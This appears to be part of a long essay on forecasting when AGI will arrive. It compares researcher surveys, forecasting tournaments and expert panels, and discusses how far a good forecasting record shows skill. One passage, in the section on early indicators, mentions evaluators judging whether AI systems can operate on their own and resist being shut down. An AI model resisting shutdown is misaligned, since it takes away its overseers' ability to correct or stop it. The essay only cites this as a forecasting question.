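AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. Grace and her colleagues ask researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". They define this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask other respondents about full automation of labour, the point when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

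| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date hardly moved in the first six years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) notes that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six years of that drop were just the time between surveys. In the next survey, after ChatGPT came out, the date was 12 years earlier. The latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, put the wait at 18 years from the time of the survey, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers were 21 months old by publication, so they predate nearly all the mathematical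 results that impressed Legg.

Someone who thought in 2016 that human-level AI would come in the 2020s therefore disagreed with most of the field. In 2019 the research group GovAI surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers and also got 2059, according to AI Impacts. The 33-year gap between that date and Legg's overstates how far ahead of his colleagues he was, because high-level machine intelligence includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, which makes it a much harder target than his minimal AGI.

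Survey forecasts are also very sensitive to wording. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can take over every occupation, so the forecast dates for these two milestones should be close. They were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey and still 56 years apart in the latest one. The people asked about full automation of occupations had first considered a list of particular jobs, which may have made the goal seem more remote. If the list did change their answers by decades, they had no firm view of when AGI would arrive.

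Even the headline date depends partly on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three people give 90%, 20% and 10% for the same year. Their mean is 40% and their median is 20%, so the choice between them could move the group's 50% date by years. The published date for the 2022 survey has varied between 2059 and 2060.

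The sample of respondents may also be skewed. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey but thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Those researchers see the newest models first, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

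### Good forecasts in 2016, bad ones in 2022

High-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 smaller milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander checked these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and was at first amazed. The experts had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it had. They had also correctly predicted that AI would master poker in 2019.

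Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. His table has between five and eight late ones, depending on whether gaps of a year or less count as late. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. AI had not become the best player of the video game Angry Birds, though the experts had been very sure it would by then.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse, although Grace asked the same questions of the same kind of researcher. Nine milestones arrived before the median date and none arrived late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. For example,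 they predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, eight years after it had done so.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. They might always give six years for a task that sounds moderately hard. In 2016 that produced dates around 2022, which turned out well, and in 2022 it produced dates around 2028, which didn't. His comparison gives this some support. The median milestone moved by three years between 2016 and 2022, whereas it would not have moved if respondents had a fixed view of the milestones, and would have moved by six years if they always said "six years".

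If he is right, much of the apparent foresight in 2016 was luck. He also found that the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Some of the 2016 answers also conflicted. People asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes said 2020, but people asked how likely it was to manage this by 2026 also said 50%. Alexander admits that his grading was subjective, since it is often hard to say when AI first managed a task.

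Three more years of results have revealed larger errors in both directions. In 2016 the experts thought AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In 2022 they moved the date to 2037, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. They had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and it still can't. AI improved faster at mathematics and more slowly at housework than researchers expected, much as Moravec's picture of the flooded landscape would suggest.

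Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no forecasting questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the users' forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened before. After s occurrences in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. So the users knew something about AI, but their advantage was about 30% smaller than on all questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or the users may have known less about the subject.

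### Benchmark contests and the tournament of 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. For June 2022, they expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of school maths competition problems, but the actual score was 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the actual score was about 67%. Their forecast was slightly low for video recognition and a little too high for recognising images altered to fool the system.

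Anyone who made a forecast after June 2022 could therefore see how badly people had underestimated language models in the previous year. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, still made the same mistake. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy on short-term questions, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate and biological weapons. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

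By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
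| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought all four results were unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Multiplying the ratios for the four rows gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That overstates the evidence, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved.

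The olympiad row also puts Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet in context. Christiano lost with a forecast of 8%. Although the conditions weren't identical, the tournament's experts gave about the same probability months later, and the superforecasters gave a much lower one. Yudkowsky's 16% was nearly twice the experts' figure and seven times the superforecasters'.

However, a table that lists only surprising events that happened always favours whoever expects the most change. A forecaster who gave every event a 100% chance would have come first. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

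The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but no better overall, and the questions about climate technology help explain why. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The total was 0.01 million. In both subjects the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The superforecasters' caution usually serves them well, but it hurt their accuracy most on AI, the one field that was moving unusually fast.

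The participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but didn't beat trend extrapolation.

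This is encouraging for Moravec and Kurzweil, who relied on extending trends, though the tournament tested trends over only two or three years.

### Does short-term accuracy tell us whom to trust about the long term?

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to find that accurate short-term forecasters agreed about the distant future, which would have given other people a reason to adopt their view, but it found no such pattern.

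So neither optimists nor pessimists can cite the tournament's best forecasters for support. But the result doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which long-term views are right. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, especially when the groups differ so little, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. Few of the questions concerned AI, so someone very good at forecasting AI could gain little from it in the overall ranking.

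The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A year later, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters' log score on this question will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids an argument about how to define AGI, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction about what he will think.

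### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did better when AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked for predictions about the end of 2025. Cotra came third among the 421 participants, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, most participants had worked or studied in AI but only for a few years, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

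| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld: operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
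| Cybench: hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet their forecasts were too low more often than too high. Epoch AI found the error about revenue the most striking. The organisers had supplied an outdated revenue figure from August 2024, but a better one would not have corrected the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple. Tripling the end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

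They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for their usefulness in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on each question. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise new kinds of weapon. But under OpenAI's rule, giving a beginner significant help also counted, and the models improved at that.

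AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums up the group as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Being about right on benchmarks doesn't show that the group's date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence is also about right. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected it after 2030 predicted the scores slightly better than people who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure what matters.

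The survey was also a much easier test than the tournament, because the respondents forecast one year ahead rather than nearly three and already knew about ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Their success doesn't show that they would have beaten the superforecasters in 2022.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing group of experts for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group, which includes computer scientists, economists and people from technology companies. The institute compares their answers with those of the public. Because the same group answers repeatedly, a change in the median is more likely than in the AI Impacts surveys to mean that people changed their minds.

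In 2026 the institute compared the panel's forecasts with recent benchmark scores and judged that the panel's median expert expected much slower progress than was taking place. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's experts had already made the same mistake, and their errors were public by then.

Wording has caused problems for the panel too. The institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that an expert could answer 23% either because they are certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" or because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The institute corrected its report, as recorded in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

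One of the panel's long-range questions may already be resolved. In 2025 the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put it at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. If Alpöge's proof with Claude counts as AI solving the problem, it came 14 years before the deadline, and an expert who said 81% would have a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.49 for one who said 30%.

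A quarter of the panel was at least as confident as the first expert, whose forecast is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the panel's median. Comparisons with the medians of the older surveys may be misleading in the same way. Some respondents to the surveys with median dates of 2040 or 2061 gave dates much closer to Legg's, but nobody will credit them because the organisers published their answers without names.

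## How much a good record says about skill

People notice Legg's forecast partly because it now looks good, so its apparent success is weaker evidence for trusting him now than it would be if they had picked him in advance.

### Choosing forecasters after the outcome

Suppose 40 people publish dates for AGI, and each has an independent 5% chance of being about right by luck. The chance that all of them miss is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one is about right. If a reader picks one of the 40 in advance, that person has only a 5% chance of being right by luck, but a reader who waits for the results will usually find someone who was.

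If 4 of the 40 have real skill, which gives them a 50% chance of being right, then on average 2 skilled people and 1.8 lucky ones will succeed. A successful forecaster therefore has about a 53% chance of being skilled. If only one of the 40 is skilled, the figure falls to about 20%. If a reader already had good reason to give one particular person a 50% chance of being skilled, that should rise to 91% when the forecast comes true. The success is equally strong evidence in all three cases, and the figures differ only because there was more or less reason beforehand to think the person was skilled.

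Gwern made his list in 2023, when he already knew which method had worked. But Legg had published probabilities and reasons in 2009, so a careful reader could have picked him out then, though few did.

Nobody knows how many forecasters to count. Legg wrote in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept AGI out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. Some of their predicted dates may have been better than his, and others much worse.

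Forecasters who publish several dates have several chances to be right. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that machines could take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If one of these predictions had come true, people would probably quote it and forget the others.

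A grader can avoid the problem by choosing whom to grade before the outcomes are known. She could list everyone who has published a forecast for 2030, then grade all of them when the year arrives, including those nobody remembers.

### Ten claims or one

Someone who believed in 2015 that neural networks would keep improving with size could have predicted better translation, speech recognition, image generation, chatbots and programming assistants. Most of these predictions follow from that one belief, so ten correct predictions of this kind are weaker evidence of skill than ten independent ones.

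Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten unrelated yes-or-no claims will get nine or more right about 1% of the time. If he instead tosses the coin once, to decide whether scale works, and bases all ten answers on the result, he can get nearly all of them right half the time.

Statisticians estimate how many independent results a set of related ones is worth with the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

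where n is the number of results and r is the average correlation between them. Ten claims with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even at 0.5 they are worth only 1.8. The same applies to failures, so a forecaster who got ten things wrong because of one bad assumption has made something closer to one mistake.

Forecasters also depend on one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. If the 40 forecasters in the earlier example formed eight groups of five, and each group shared a date, the chance that at least one forecaster succeeded by luck would fall from 87% to 34%. But any success would then be shared by five people, who would seem to confirm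 one another. Legg traced his date to reading Kurzweil, so the closeness of their dates, 2028 and 2029, is hardly independent confirmation of either.

Predictions are most informative about skill when people with the same basic belief disagreed on them. For example, Gwern and Cotra both believed in scaling in 2020, but they could not work out from that belief alone when AGI would arrive or how companies would respond.

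### Right for the wrong reasons

Two forecasters in 1997 could have given North Korea the same 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years for different reasons. One could have thought it had a 20% chance of surviving that long and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other could have thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors give this example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

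North Korea did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Both forecasters would get a Brier score of 0.67, although one had understood the weapons programme and the other the regime. Anyone who saw only their scores would not know whom to ask about either subject.

One of the real forecasters in 1997 gave much better reasons, writing that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and that nationalism in those regions was stronger than sanctions. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast. The details and the reasoning support each other, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a forecast that gave only a date.

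Most arguments about AI are partly right, and how much a false premise matters depends on how the premises fit together. One false premise breaks an argument that needs all of its premises, but if the premises are separate routes to the same result, one sound route can be enough. For example, two independent routes that each have a 50% chance of working give a 75% chance of success, and without one of them the chance is still 50%.

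A grader can remove the false premise and ask whether the forecaster would still have had good reason to give that date. Without the neuroscience, Legg would still have had good reason for his date, but not for his confidence in it. Gwern would not have had good reason to give 2027, because that date depended on a rate of growth in computing that had already stopped.

Kurzweil falls in between. He was right about hardware but wrong about where the software would come from, so his record gives readers little reason to trust him about what comes next.

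A forecaster's reasons matter less when she has many independent results. If she beats everyone else on 200 unrelated questions, she has probably found something useful, even if she explains it badly. But if her record is a single date for AGI, her reasons are almost all the evidence we have about her next forecast. A critic with hindsight can find a mistake in any long argument, so it helps if forecasters say in advance which premises their dates depend on.

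### Forecasters who help to cause the outcome

Legg and Amodei were partly describing what they planned to do. Legg published his forecast in December 2009 and co-founded DeepMind the next year. In the same post, he said he hoped to spend most of 2010 studying the learning methods he expected to take the place of the cortex. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic, whose models have become some of the main evidence for his views.

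This makes a correct date weaker evidence of how well a forecaster predicts events he can't influence. Suppose AI would reach some level in 2033 without his company and in 2030 with it. His forecast of 2030 would be exactly right, but it would have been three years early without his company's work. The forecast should still get full marks for accuracy, because he was entitled to take his own plans into account.

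Amodei's prediction about AI-written code shows the difference, because it came closest to being right inside Anthropic, where he was in charge.

A builder who also sells the technology has another reason to predict early dates, because such predictions help attract investors and staff. This concern applies more to what Legg and Amodei say now than to a blog post from 2009.

But predicting that a method will work doesn't make it work. When OpenAI decided to train GPT-3, it couldn't control how far the model's error would fall. DeepMind had good reason to want its research on brain-like modules to succeed, but most of it didn't. A builder's correct forecast that a method will work is therefore still good evidence of skill, especially since builders risk their money and careers on being right. In Legg's case, the most important language models also came from a rival, OpenAI. His company influenced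 OpenAI, but he didn't control what it built or whether it worked.

Builders also see results before other people do. This should make their short-term forecasts more accurate, so outsiders have good reason to listen to them about the next year or two. But that accuracy doesn't show that they would forecast equally well without the inside information.

Forecasters can also affect the outcome. Kurzweil helped persuade Legg, who then built an AI company. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile might prove wrong about the spread of nuclear weapons if governments shared their fears and worked harder to stop it. If governments slow AI down because somebody has forecast disaster in 2030, the forecast may look wrong because they acted on it. *AI 2027* now avoids part of this problem by giving dates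 that assume no deliberate slowdown.

### From short forecasts to long ones

If forecasters who were accurate over a year or two were also accurate over decades, we could tell whom to trust about AGI before it arrived. Muehlhauser looked for evidence of this in his report for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He searched for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, considered grading some himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done similar work.

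He found he could learn very little from any of it. One forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it's unclear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts could be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the commissioned study found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. They also had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check.

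The best evidence he had on how accuracy changes with time came from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier outcome. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. These results are compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but a year is a short period from which to extrapolate to 20 years.

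Tetlock and his colleagues also collected longer-range forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. They counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally, and compared them with well-educated generalists.

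| Subject and period | Brier score from always giving the base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate method is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts still beat it easily on 10-year and 25-year forecasts. On the 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% when a country went nuclear and 9% when it didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, however far ahead they looked.

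So long-range skill can exist, since experts who had an edge at five years still had one at 25. But there were only 15 nuclear experts across the two years, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They suspect that the nuclear experts did better because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. Some AI questions may likewise be easier to forecast than others. Moravec forecast the price of computing well, using a long trend, but did badly on household robots, for which he had no such trend. For the date of AGI, there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a base rate.

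A good record can also depend on a disaster not having happened. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The experts scored better because nobody did, but a nuclear war in those ten years would have reversed the ranking. Similarly, people who say that AGI is far away will look accurate every year until it arrives.

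The same two groups gave almost identical forecasts for the next century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which had been more accurate over 25 years doesn't help a reader choose between them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about distant risks in its 2022 tournament. In 2030 it will be able to check whether the people who did well over the first three years also did well over eight.

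### Early indicators

People who disagree about the distant future can avoid the wait by agreeing on an earlier indicator whose result should change their minds. Suppose Ann gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance and Bob gives it 10%. They choose an indicator for 2028, such as whether an AI system has run a small business for six months without help.

| | Chance of the indicator | AGI by 2040 if it happens | AGI by 2040 if it doesn't | AGI by 2040 now |
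|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Bob | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

The last column must be the average of the two before it, weighted by the chance of each result. For Ann this is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. The gap between their forecasts narrows from 50 points to 40 if the indicator happens, and to 25 if it doesn't. They also learn who was better at predicting the indicator.

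Tetlock and colleagues would add rules for such contests. Each side must first explain the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. Both must then say how much each possible result would change their view, and agree to limit the excuses they can make afterwards. Reviewers would mark down anyone who broke a commitment without offering a new, testable explanation.

The main objection is that people who disagree about the long run often expect much the same in the short run. The tournament's organisers found this in 2023, when they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median forecast was a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer. One of the best was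 whether evaluators would judge AI systems able to operate on their own and resist being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same trouble, and the one bet they made provided only about one bit of evidence. Early indicators can show who understands the next few years, but much of the argument about AGI is about what happens after that.

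### Predicting other forecasters

One of the more informative indicators for both groups in 2023 was whether their own peers would change their minds. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose something similar in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, with tournaments that score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements as well as events.

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides good forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

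They could also converge on a lazy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, no one would gain by changing her answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, the others do best by doing it too.

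Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people in June 2021. Each person answered ten questions, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that resolved by the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the lottery group's average. The lottery group's own median was 0.34 better than that average, because a few very bad forecasts pulled the average down. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

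This shows that people will work about as hard to match good forecasters as to predict events. But the questions resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened. On a question about 2100, each team would have only the other team's opinion to match.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for agreeing with the consensus, even when the consensus is wrong. Karger and colleagues partly answer this for cases where one person knows something the others don't. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This doesn't help when everyone has the same information and most of them misjudge it. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing forecasters with strong records, but those records come mostly from short-term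 questions, and the superforecasters of 2022 badly underestimated AI.

Legg would have scored badly under this system in 2009 if he had given his own date and the other team's median had been 2040, which was AGI researchers' median that year for passing a Turing test. He would have scored best by answering 2040, whatever he believed. Organisers could instead ask each forecaster for both her own date and her guess at the other team's median. They could score the guess immediately and keep her own date on record until the outcome is known.
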